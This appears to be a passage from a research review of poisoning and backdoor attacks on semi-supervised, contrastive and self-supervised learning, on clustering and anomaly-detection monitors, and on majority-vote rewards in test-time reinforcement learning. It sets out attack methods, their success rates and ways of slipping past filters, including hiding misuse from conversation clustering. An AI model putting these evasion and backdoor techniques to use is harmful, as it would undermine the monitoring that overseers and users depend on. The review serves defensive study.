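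On CIFAR-10, poisoning the data with a chain of about 50 pictures, or 0.1% of the data, succeeded in 5 to 7 of 8 attempts, depending on the training method. Across three datasets, the average success rate was 67% with 0.1% of the data poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. Some pictures were much harder to attack than others, and Carlini could not find out why.

Carlini contrasts the 0.1% with the 1% that attackers need for the same result in fully supervised learning when they leave all labels correct. The tenfold gap is only suggestive, because the 1% comes from other researchers' attacks, which use different methods. Carlini's attacker also knew one of the labelled pictures. Without that knowledge, all the attacks made the model misclassify the target, but only about half produced the label the attacker wanted, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

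Another of Carlini's experiments is more informative about labels because it varies the number of correct labels while keeping the attack the same. On CIFAR-10, increasing the labels from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's successes from 5 in 8 attempts to 1 with a training method called MixMatch, and from 5 to 2 with one called UDA. With FixMatch, the number stayed at 7. On a dataset of house numbers, the extra labels made hardly any difference. Correct labels may therefore offer some protection against poison elsewhere in the data, but eight attempts per setting are too few to say how much.

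The more accurate training methods were easier to poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three most accurate methods but rarely against four older ones. When Carlini weakened the accurate methods, they became harder to poison. A method that learns more from unlabelled data presumably also learns more from the poisoned examples in it, although Carlini concedes that the attack may simply be better suited to the newer methods.

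Pseudo-labels do restrict the attacker in one way. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) reports tests of backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning, with 100 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, and concludes that for an attack to work, the poisoned pictures should really belong to the class the attacker wants. An attack that depended on wrong labels failed because the model did not assign the labels the attack needed.

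Carlini looked for automatic filters to defend against the chain attack, because having people check every unlabelled picture would cost about as much as having them label it. If the attacker makes the chain by blending two pictures, the pictures in it lie on a straight line in the space of pixel values, and a program can find them in under ten minutes. An attacker can avoid detection by using an image generator to make more natural intermediate pictures. That version of the attack worked in 9 of 10 trials, at a poisoning rate of 1%.

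A second filter monitors how the model's predictions change during training. The prediction for an ordinary picture depends a little on many others, whereas the prediction for a picture in the poisoned chain depends almost entirely on its neighbours in the chain. Carlini recorded how each prediction changed from one pass to the next and looked for pictures whose changes closely followed those of a few others. When the attack had worked, this separated poisoned from clean pictures perfectly. When the attack had failed, the filter still found all the poison but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean pictures. The developer has to train the model twice, once to find the poison and once without it. Carlini expects later attacks to get past this filter.

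### When the attacker also writes the captions

The smallest poisoning rates come from models that learn from captioned pictures. OpenAI's CLIP uses a contrastive loss that pairs each picture with its caption instead of another view of the picture. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained such models on 3 million captioned pictures from the web.

To make the model misclassify one chosen picture, the researchers added copies of it with captions describing something else. Three such picture-caption pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, produced the chosen mistake 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. For a backdoor, they put a small patch on various pictures and gave them all captions about the same kind of object. With 300 of these pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the model classified half of all patched pictures as that kind of object.

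The captions had to vary because a model can reduce the loss by changing how it represents the caption instead of the picture, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to control how it represents pictures. With many different captions, changing the representation of the picture is easier than changing the representations of all the captions.

These results are often useful as a warning about web data, but they provide little evidence about the effect of removing labels. A caption that describes a cat as a basketball functions as a wrong label, written by the attacker. CLIP still learns from captions as labels, but no human reviews them.

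The tiny percentages are also misleading, because the dataset was so large and, above some minimum, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, and the backdoor worked about equally well throughout. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only once the dataset passed a million.

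The table therefore gives both. Its third row shows a backdoor version of the composite attack, in which Liu, Jia and Gong joined images containing a trigger to images of the target class.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Share of data | Number | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, one chosen picture | Pictures | 0.1% | About 50 | 5 to 7 of 8 attempts |
| Liu and colleagues, one chosen picture | Pictures | 1% | 500 | 5 to 9 of 10 attempts |
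| Liu and colleagues, backdoor | Pictures | 1% | 500 | 97% of test pictures |
| Carlini and Terzis, one chosen picture | Pictures and captions | 0.0001% | 3 | 40% of attempts |
| Carlini and Terzis, backdoor | Pictures and captions | 0.01% | 300 | 50% of test pictures |

The two backdoors differ a hundredfold in poisoning rate, but less than twofold in the number of poisoned examples. Captions do seem to make attacks on a single picture much easier, as expected if they act as labels. But the datasets, models and training methods all differ, so even this evidence is only suggestive. Measuring the effect of labels requires running the same attack on both kinds of training.

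### Ruining a model for every input

Removing labels helps most clearly against indiscriminate attacks. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) tested two attacks designed for supervised learning. Both add imperceptible noise to every training picture and leave the labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score about 10%, the attacks cut a supervised classifier's accuracy to 9% and 20%. When SimCLR, which doesn't use labels, trained an encoder on the same poisoned pictures, a classifier built on that encoder reached 82% and 91%, compared with 92% on clean data.

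The supervised attacks add a different kind of noise to each class, so a supervised model learns to identify the class from the noise and ignores the picture. A contrastive model is trained without class labels, so its training does not reward linking the noise to the class.

He, Zha and Katabi then designed noise to target the contrastive loss itself. The noise survives cropping and colour changes, and makes the two views of a picture easy for a model to match without learning what the picture shows. When pictures of the same class shared the same noise, SimCLR's accuracy fell to between 61% and 68%, depending on how the researchers generated the noise. The same noise left supervised learning with an accuracy of about 10%. Noise made separately for each picture reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 45%.

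Contrastive learning held up better than supervised learning against every attack the researchers tried on both. Some of this advantage may come from heavy cropping and recolouring, which supervised training often omits, rather than from the missing labels. With half the data poisoned, SimCLR's accuracy was 84% to 86%, about the same as if it had trained on the clean half alone. The protection therefore matters little against an outsider, who could hardly alter enough pictures to do much damage. The researchers mainly have in mind a dataset's owner, who can alter all of it and may want to stop others from training on it.

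### Planting a backdoor without labels

Backdoors need far less poisoned data, and the results are mixed. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) put a small coloured patch on about 650 pictures, which made up half of the target class and 0.5% of the dataset. They trained a classifier with clean labels and tested it on 5,000 pictures with the patch. With three methods that train a model to represent different views of the same picture similarly, the classifier wrongly put an average of 461, 1,442 and 830 pictures in the target class. Without the attack, the figures were all below 25.

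The attack had little effect on two older self-supervised methods, which learn by solving picture puzzles or detecting rotation. But they also learned much less, reaching about 20% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 50% to 62% for the other three. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, had the highest accuracy of all and wrongly put only 82 pictures in the target class. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend heavily on how a method makes its own training task, and "self-supervised" is too broad a category to call safe or unsafe. Saha and colleagues caution that they tested the autoencoder differently, by retraining the whole network on labelled pictures, which may have weakened the backdoor.

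The attack also had little effect at a rate of 0.05%, and the paper includes no test of it on supervised learning. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) argued that the patch was simply a poor trigger, since cropping often removes it. They instead used a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

Their explanation of why this works uses a simplified model. If x is a picture of the target class and r is the trigger, they assume that the encoder represents the poisoned picture as a mixture, (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where α is the strength of the trigger. Writing x⁺ and r⁺ for the same things in the second view, the similarity that training tries to increase is

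(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The last term is the backdoor. To increase it, the encoder has to move the trigger and the target class closer together. The factor α(1 − α) is small if the trigger is very weak or very strong, so the attacker has to choose a strength in between. In experiments, the attack's success rate rose to 100% as the trigger grew stronger, then fell to zero as it grew stronger still. A supervised model has no such upper limit on trigger strength, because it can learn to link the trigger to the target label and ignore the rest of the picture.

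With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. On ImageNet-100, a set of more varied photos in 100 classes, it succeeded only 20% to 39% of the time. The paper's headline success rate of 99% requires a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned data. Its conclusion that self-supervised and supervised learning are "comparably vulnerable" fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the ImageNet-100 results.

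A year later, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), by much the same team, compared the two kinds of training directly. The team poisoned 1% of the data with the same type of trigger for both, and adjusted the length of training to make accuracy on clean pictures similar. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
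|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 98.4% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

On CIFAR-10, two of the three contrastive methods were easier to attack than supervised learning. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, all three were somewhat harder to attack, and on ImageNet-100 the attack succeeded less than half as often. Removing labels gave substantial protection only on ImageNet-100, and the attack remained a serious threat on all three datasets.

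The experiment has two limitations. This version of ImageNet-100 had 500 training pictures per class, so poisoning 1% of the data meant altering as many pictures as the entire target class contains. Few real attackers could do that. The researchers also made the supervised attacker leave the labels correct, to keep the comparison fair. This is the right test for an outsider who can only publish pictures, but it doesn't cover a dishonest labeller.

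### What the attacker has to know, and who would notice

In these backdoor attacks, the attacker still needs to know which pictures belong to the same class. When Saha and colleagues put their patch on 6,500 pictures from all classes, ten times as many as before, accuracy on patched pictures dropped by only about 5 percentage points. An attacker can easily pick out pictures of dogs, but may not be able to sort medical or microscope images.

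Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, showed that an attacker can use an algorithm instead of labels to choose which pictures to poison. The attacker runs the pictures through an existing encoder and poisons a group with similar encodings. A standard clustering algorithm usually finds groups that belong mostly to one class, but its results depend on a random starting point and are sometimes little better than chance. Wang and colleagues got more reliable groups by selecting pictures that closely resemble each other but not the rest. Both methods beat random selection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. Without labels, however, the attacker cannot decide in advance which class the backdoor will lead to, and can only make the model fail when the trigger appears.

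A backdoor may be harder to find in a contrastive model than in a supervised one. In supervised training, the model quickly learns the trigger as a simple, separate rule, and some defences look for examples that the model learns suspiciously fast. In 2023, Li and colleagues used such a defence to remove 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and it caught 93% of the poison in supervised learning but 2% in contrastive learning. Poisoned pictures in contrastive training work by blending in with the target class, so the model learns them about as fast as clean ones. A second detector, which looks for unusual groups of vectors, caught 63% of the poison in supervised learning and 28% in contrastive learning. Both defences were developed for supervised attacks, and Carlini's filter suggests that a defence made for a particular label-free method can do much better, at least until attackers adapt to it.

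*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, still describes contrastive learning as susceptible to both poisoning and backdoors. New attacks also continue to appear, including *DSBA* (2026), a backdoor attack on self-supervised learning.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. They learn mainly by predicting missing or upcoming text, which is closer to filling in hidden parts of a picture than to matching two crops of it. The weak effect of poisoning on masked autoencoders is therefore mildly encouraging, but one small experiment on pictures is weak evidence, and Carlini had already pointed to successful poisoning of language models through web text in 2021. The chain of pseudo-labels may be a more relevant warning for oversight, because internal coherence maximization also bases each guessed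 label on the others. An attacker who supplies some of the examples might therefore influence the labels given to the rest.

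## Can an attacker steer a clustering or an anomaly detector through the data it groups?

Monitoring can also work without labels. A security company may collect thousands of suspicious files, and an AI company may handle far more conversations than its staff could read. Clustering algorithms group similar files or conversations so that an analyst can examine a few from each group instead of all of them. Anomaly detectors build a model of ordinary activity and flag whatever differs from it.

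But much of the data comes from the people under observation. A clustering places each file according to the others, so an attacker can change how an analyst treats a file without touching it, whereas someone who labels files one at a time can give the same answer whatever else is in the collection.

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) defines two such attacks. In poisoning, which the paper defines more narrowly than usual, the attacker adds items to make the grouping of everyone else's data as wrong as possible. In obfuscation, the attacker alters certain items so that they end up in a group of innocent items, and tries to leave the rest of the grouping unchanged.

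### Building a bridge between groups

Single-linkage clustering starts with each item in its own group and joins groups whose nearest members lie within a chosen distance. Suppose the items are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and the joining distance is 2.5. The gap between 2 and 6 is too wide, so the algorithm forms two groups. If an attacker adds the number 4, which is 2 away from both groups, all seven numbers become one group.

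An analyst who noticed this could shorten the joining distance to 1.5, which restores the two groups and leaves 4 by itself. That works only because the members of each real group are close together. If they were 2 apart, any distance short enough to break the bridge would break up the groups too.

Biggio and colleagues clustered 330 images each of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, then added images that lay halfway between two groups. When the attacker controlled just 0.2% of the data, or about two images, the number of groups jumped from 3 to 100, the most the researchers allowed. At 1%, the images of a digit were scattered over about 33 groups. Almost every group still contained only one digit, so the attack made the clustering useless rather than misleading.

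In the same study, adding 25 points to a set of 475 malicious programs raised the number of groups from about 9 to between 20 and 25. Adding random points did not work as an attack on either dataset, because the algorithm put each one in its own group. The attacker needs to know where the gaps between groups are, and Biggio and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of the data and the algorithm. They also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by having the algorithm use whichever number of groups gave the result closest to the one on clean data.

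A year later, Biggio and colleagues tried the bridging attack on Malheur, the open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. This is harder because the attacker cannot place a program wherever they like among the others. Malheur describes each program by the kinds of action it performs, and a poisoned program must still work as malware, or analysts might not collect it. The attacker therefore takes a real malicious program and only adds actions, until it is about equally similar to two groups. Adding 2% poisoned programs cut the number of groups from 40 to 5, and adding 5% left a single group, so an analyst could no longer use the groups to write detection rules for each malware family.

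The attack did less well on malware from 2013, where it stalled before merging all the groups. The best available bridges were too unlike both neighbouring groups, so Malheur left them on their own. Biggio and colleagues suspect the attack stalled because this dataset gave the attacker fewer kinds of action to choose from, but the difference was small (78 instead of 85). They also switched off a Malheur option that first reduces the data to a few representative programs. With it on, they would have had to redesign the attack.

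In the 2013 study, Biggio and colleagues tested obfuscation by adding 100 handwritten 3s and shifting each one towards the most similar 6. After a moderate shift, the 3s joined the group of 6s but still looked much like 3s. Shifting them further made the attack less successful, and some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. At the moderate setting, some of the altered 3s lay between the two groups and acted as a bridge for the others. An attacker might therefore need to alter only a few items to bring in the rest, but Biggio and colleagues did not test this.

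Obfuscation is probably the greater danger for monitoring, because an analyst would surely notice 40 groups collapsing into one but has little reason to re-examine a benign group that has gained a few members.

### Moving a centre

Bridges work because single linkage compares two groups only by their nearest members. In k-means, the developer chooses the number of groups, and each group has a centre. The algorithm assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. In the example above, the centres settle at 1 and 7. Adding the number 4 shifts one centre slightly, but the six original numbers stay in their groups.

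An attacker can do more damage by adding the number 30. It joins the second group and moves that group's centre from 7 to 12.75. The number 6 is now closer to the first centre, so it joins the first group, which moves the second centre to 15. Then 7 and 8 join the first group too. The original groups have merged, and the second group contains only the attacker's number.

Such an extreme point is easy to spot, and it would have to be even more extreme in a group of thousands. An attacker can be less conspicuous by pushing items near the boundary across it. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) gives a toy example in which slightly shifting 50 of 5,000 points made k-means put them in the other group.

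Later that year, the same researchers looked for a single alteration that would also move points the attacker had not touched. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) calls these "spill-over" points and explains how they can arise in k-means. Suppose a group has n₁ members and its centre is c₁. The attacker moves one member, x, to the exact centre of the other group. The other centre does not change, but the first one moves to c₁′, where

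c₁ − c₁′ = (x − c₁) / (n₁ − 1)

If x was on the side facing the other group, the first centre moves away from that group, and the boundary shifts in the same direction. A point that was just inside the boundary can then change groups. The effect shrinks as the group grows. With 101 members and x 10 units from its centre, directly towards the other group, the centre moves by 0.1 and the boundary by 0.05, so only points in that narrow strip change groups.

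Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, used a better search method, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and randomly varies its earlier attempts. It looks for the alteration ε that minimises

φ(C(X), C(X + ε)) + λ · ‖ε‖₀ · ‖ε‖∞

Here X is the data, C is the clustering algorithm, and φ measures how similar the groupings are before and after the attack. The second term keeps the attack inconspicuous by penalizing the number of values changed, ‖ε‖₀, and the largest single change, ‖ε‖∞. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

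The table compares the two methods when the attacker could alter only one item. Ward's method is a kind of hierarchical clustering that joins the two groups whose merger would least increase the spread within groups.

| Data | Algorithm | Number of items | Items that changed groups, Chhabra and colleagues | Items that changed groups, Cinà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 4 and 1 | Ward | 363 | 24 | 24 |
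| Small digit images, 9 and 8 | Ward | 354 | 21 | 21 |
| Larger digit images, 4 and 1 | Ward | 400 | 11 | 12 |
| Larger digit images, 3 and 2 | Ward | 400 | 2 | 12 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 400 | 5 | 5 |
| Wheat kernels | k-means | 140 | 2 | 2 |

The k-means figures include the altered item, so in the wheat data only one other kernel changed groups. The better search did not raise these figures, which fits the formula. Ward's method was more fragile, presumably because one altered item can change an early merger and every later one.

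Chhabra and colleagues used their own measure to check that the altered item was not an extreme outlier. But Cinà and colleagues found that some of the altered images had impossible pixel values, which a simple range check would catch. Restricting the pixels to the allowed range reduced the spill-over in two of the digit tests, from 24 to 21 and from 11 to 9.

Both methods are "black-box" attacks, meaning the attacker does not know which algorithm is in use. The attacker still needs the data and has to see how the system groups altered versions of it. Cinà and colleagues queried the system 110 times per attack, and few companies would let an outsider rerun their monitoring system that often.

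Access to the exact data may matter less. Cinà and colleagues designed the alterations on 1,600 clothing images, and the same alterations also worsened the clustering of a separate sample from the same source. When they altered many items at once, every algorithm they tried produced worse clusters, though k-means held up better than spectral clustering, which groups items by their network of similarities.

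### Which algorithms held up best

*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison of hierarchical and density-based algorithms. It sped up the genetic attack by using a substitute algorithm that updates an existing clustering instead of starting again each time, which works because most of the data stays the same between attempts. With 1% of the data altered, this made the attack about 27 times faster on a set of 4,000 digit images.

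They then tested the altered data on six algorithms. Two of these, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN*, build groups from densely packed regions and treat isolated items as noise. Complete linkage joins groups according to the distance between their farthest members, and average linkage uses the average distance between members. The scores below measure how closely the grouping after the attack matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no more agreement than chance.

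| Algorithm | Digits, 1% altered | Digits, 10% altered | Newsgroup posts, 5% altered | Newsgroup posts, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

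In the 10% columns, the attacker could also change each item more. Single linkage and DBSCAN did no worse there, so the smaller attack had apparently done nearly all the possible damage.

The pattern makes sense because an attacker can easily bridge two clusters when the algorithm follows chains of close neighbours. Complete linkage is harder to bridge because it compares the farthest points in two clusters, and points at 0 and 8 remain 8 apart whatever an attacker puts between them.

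However, Villani and colleagues built this version of the attack to fool HDBSCAN*, so it makes the other algorithms look sturdier than they are. They also attacked each algorithm directly. For Ward's method on the newsgroup posts, the direct attack brought the score down from 0.93 to 0.58, not far from the 0.49 for HDBSCAN*. Choosing a sturdier algorithm clearly helps against an attacker who has to guess which one is in use, but much less against one who knows.

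The newsgroup posts are the closest of these datasets to an AI company's usage logs. None of the clustering experiments above used real conversations with AI systems, and attacking a clustering of those would probably be harder. Villani and colleagues used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, and their attack changed those numbers rather than the post. A real attacker would have to write a text that produced the right numbers, much as the attacker on Malheur had to build a working program. Users can add conversations, but they normally can't alter other people's or see how the company groups conversations.

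However, a user could hide misuse by making a few conversations look like they are about an innocent topic, without spoiling the whole clustering. If the company groups conversations by overall subject, this may not require knowing the algorithm.

Developers have few ready-made defences. In 2023, Mohus and Li found a noticeable lack of them across unsupervised learning, apart from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result and is mainly used to protect personal data.

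### Shifting what counts as normal

Many anomaly detectors keep updating themselves because ordinary activity changes over time. An attacker can exploit this by sending slightly unusual data that the detector still accepts, waiting for it to adjust, and then sending data that is a little more unusual.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort it takes to steer a very simple detector. The detector stores the mean c of past data, flags a new point x if the distance ‖x − c‖ exceeds a fixed radius r, and updates the mean with every point it accepts. To get a harmful point outside the radius accepted, the attacker keeps sending points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the harmful point, so that each one moves the mean toward it.

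Suppose the detector starts with n points and keeps every point it receives. The first attack point moves the centre by about r/n, where r is the detector's radius. Each later point moves it less because the mean covers more data, so moving the centre by D radii takes about n(e^D − 1) attack points. With n = 1,000, a shift of 3 radii takes about 19,000 points and a shift of 6 radii takes about 402,000.

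But a detector that never discards old points also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Giving every new point the same weight, 1/n, keeps the detector up to date but makes it much easier to corrupt. Each attack point then moves the centre by r/n, so the attacker needs only nD points, and the same shifts take 3,000 and 6,000 points.

These figures assume that all the new data comes from the attacker. Honest data pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the data, and suppose that the detector accepts all honest points and that they average out at the original centre. Once the centre has moved D radii, each attack point moves it forward by 1/n of a radius, while an honest point moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives

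D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore shift the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With 50% the limit is one radius, and with 80% it is four. A service where anyone can open many accounts cheaply may not have this protection, because one attacker could send a large share of the data.

The calculation also becomes too optimistic when the centre has moved far, because the detector starts rejecting honest points, which then no longer pull the centre back. But each rejected honest point is a false alarm, and an operator is likely to notice an increase in false alarms. Kloft and Laskov proved that capping the false alarm rate limits the attacker's gain, and their experiments with real web traffic agreed with their bounds. They also kept the radius fixed, because an attacker could also manipulate a radius that the detector adjusted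 itself.

Their proofs apply to one simple detector that measures distance from a mean. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a more complex detector that monitors traffic on large networks. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic normally varies most, and flags traffic that these directions do not explain. An attacker who plans to flood a certain route can send extra traffic of varying volume along it beforehand. PCA may then treat variation on that route as normal.

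Moderate amounts of such traffic substantially improved the attacker's chances of going undetected. Having PCA keep more directions did not help the defender. Rubinstein and colleagues instead proposed a detector based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. The median is one such statistic. If an attacker adds a fourth value, 30, to the numbers 6, 7 and 8, the mean rises from 7 to 12.75, but the median rises only to 7.5. The median offers no protection once the attacker supplies more than half of the data.

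## What happens when the reward is the model's own agreement or confidence?

A developer can compute an intrinsic reward by asking a model the same question many times and rewarding its most common answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *TTRL* to develop test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions before it answers them, without using their solutions. Anyone who can add questions can therefore influence the training.

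### Rewarding the most common answer

For each question, the model writes 64 responses. A program extracts the final answer from each, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then uses 32 of the responses, each of which earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the rewarded responses more likely. The updated model then answers again, and the vote is repeated.

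On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, TTRL raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model from 12.9% correct to 40.2%. The same model got slightly worse on graduate-level science questions. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the later *TTPO* (2026) averaged 62.6% using majority votes alone, against 61.7% for a method that trained with the correct answers. Its leads on two smaller models were narrower.

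Voting helps even with problems the model usually gets wrong, because a wrong pseudo-label (the model's most common answer) can still produce mostly correct rewards. When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME, the pseudo-label was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model's ten answers are 7, 7, 12 and seven other distinct numbers. The pseudo-label is 7, so the two 7s are wrongly rewarded and the 12 wrongly earns nothing. The other seven answers are wrong and correctly earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are correct.

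This works only when the wrong answers are scattered. If eight of the ten answers had been 7, nearly all the rewards would have been wrong. An attacker who can write questions would presumably look for ones that lead the model to the same wrong answer most of the time.

### How a narrow lead becomes certainty

He and colleagues worked out where this kind of training leads. They start from the same problem as DPO, in which β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Here the reference is the current model. Since the reward is either 1 or 0, the exact solution multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and rescales the rest. If the majority answer has a share p of the probability now, its share after a full update is

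p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The table shows two cases for one question with β = 1. In the first, the correct answer starts with probability 0.45, a wrong answer with 0.40, and other answers share the remaining 0.15. The second case moves 0.03 from the correct answer to the wrong one, so they start at 0.42 and 0.43.

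| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, correct | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Case 1, wrong | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Case 2, correct | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Case 2, wrong | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

A shift of three percentage points at the start decides which answer takes over. Preference labels are less sensitive to such shifts. If 45 judges favoured one answer and 40 the other, the Bradley-Terry model would give the first a lead of log(45/40), or 0.12. If three judges switched to the second answer, the lead would become −0.02. Both values show that the judges were almost evenly split, which a majority vote doesn't record.

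He et al. prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. If each update goes all the way to the optimum, the combined share of all other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) per update. Real training takes only one small step towards the optimum before the next vote, so the shares change more slowly than the table suggests. He et al. extend the analysis to the other intrinsic rewards, which also strengthen whatever preference the model already had.

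The first assumption is doubtful when the vote is close. In case 1, the wrong answer would win about three out of ten draws of 64 votes by chance alone. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that when the answers to a question are fragmented, another round of sampling may produce a different pseudo-label.

An obvious fix is to skip close votes. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) accept a majority answer as a pseudo-label only if it meets strict consensus criteria, and they also train the model away from answers that look unreliable. This should make near-ties harder to exploit, but it doesn't obviously help when the model agrees strongly on a wrong answer.

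### Collapse without an attacker

The sharpening can damage a model even if nobody has tampered with the questions. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems, using majority voting for the reward. At first it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the agreement among its answers kept rising.

They found the same rise and fall with five intrinsic rewards, though the models failed in different ways.

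| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Giving the most common answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Next-word predictions far from an even spread over the vocabulary | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all the words written | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the words written | Text became repetitive |
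| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next word | Text became repetitive |

The probability reward favours short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of the words, so every extra word lowers the score. A model that gives each word a probability of 99% scores 0.90 for ten words and 0.37 for a hundred. Averaging over the words removes this bias but rewards the model for repeating predictable words.

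He and colleagues then adjusted the training settings for each reward and combined the most stable ones. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. In another experiment, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using the trajectory-level reward. Only two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model just became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

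*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with majority voting. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to quite different questions and earning the full reward, because all its responses agreed. The correct answers still appeared in its reasoning. In a question about a sugar solution, for instance, it calculated the right mass, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as the final answer.

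The convergence proof doesn't cover the case where a model learns to give the same answer to every question, which is a very easy way to agree with itself. The proof treats each question separately and assumes that the leading answer never changes, but one set of weights produces the answers to all the questions.

Wrong labels did less damage than having no labels. Rahman and colleagues also trained models using an answer key with some correct answers replaced by the model's most common mistake. With up to 30% of the key wrong, most models did about as well as with a clean one. With majority voting instead of a key, only models specialised in maths improved. This is probably because errors in a fixed key stay the same during training, while errors in a vote reinforce themselves. However, the researchers chose the questions to corrupt at random, and an attacker would choose more carefully.

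Rahman and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could learn from majority votes after they trained it on worked reasoning, and that it gained more if they had also given it extra pretraining on maths.

Average accuracy can hide much of the damage. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while training three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch and got worse at 21.6%. The weakest model got worse at 53.8% of the problems in one benchmark, although its overall accuracy held steady or rose slightly. A stronger model got worse at only 0.8% of the same problems.

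Lin and colleagues found that majority answers often change early in training and then settle. In the weakest model, among the problems that ended badly, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first but almost never by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the model rarely recovered. An attacker who wanted to tip a close vote would therefore do best to act early in training.

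The rate at which majority answers change also drops before accuracy does, so it can serve as a warning without labels. Lin and colleagues used it to weaken rewards while votes were unstable, keep some reward for common minority answers and skip updates on risky problems. In the weakest model, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

### Do small sets of questions prevent collapse?

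He et al. have a good reply to much of this. In runs of 600 training steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds gave the same result.

Wrong pseudo-labels did little harm when the training set was small. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers but still improved on two other maths benchmarks. They argue that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. By one measure, the model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

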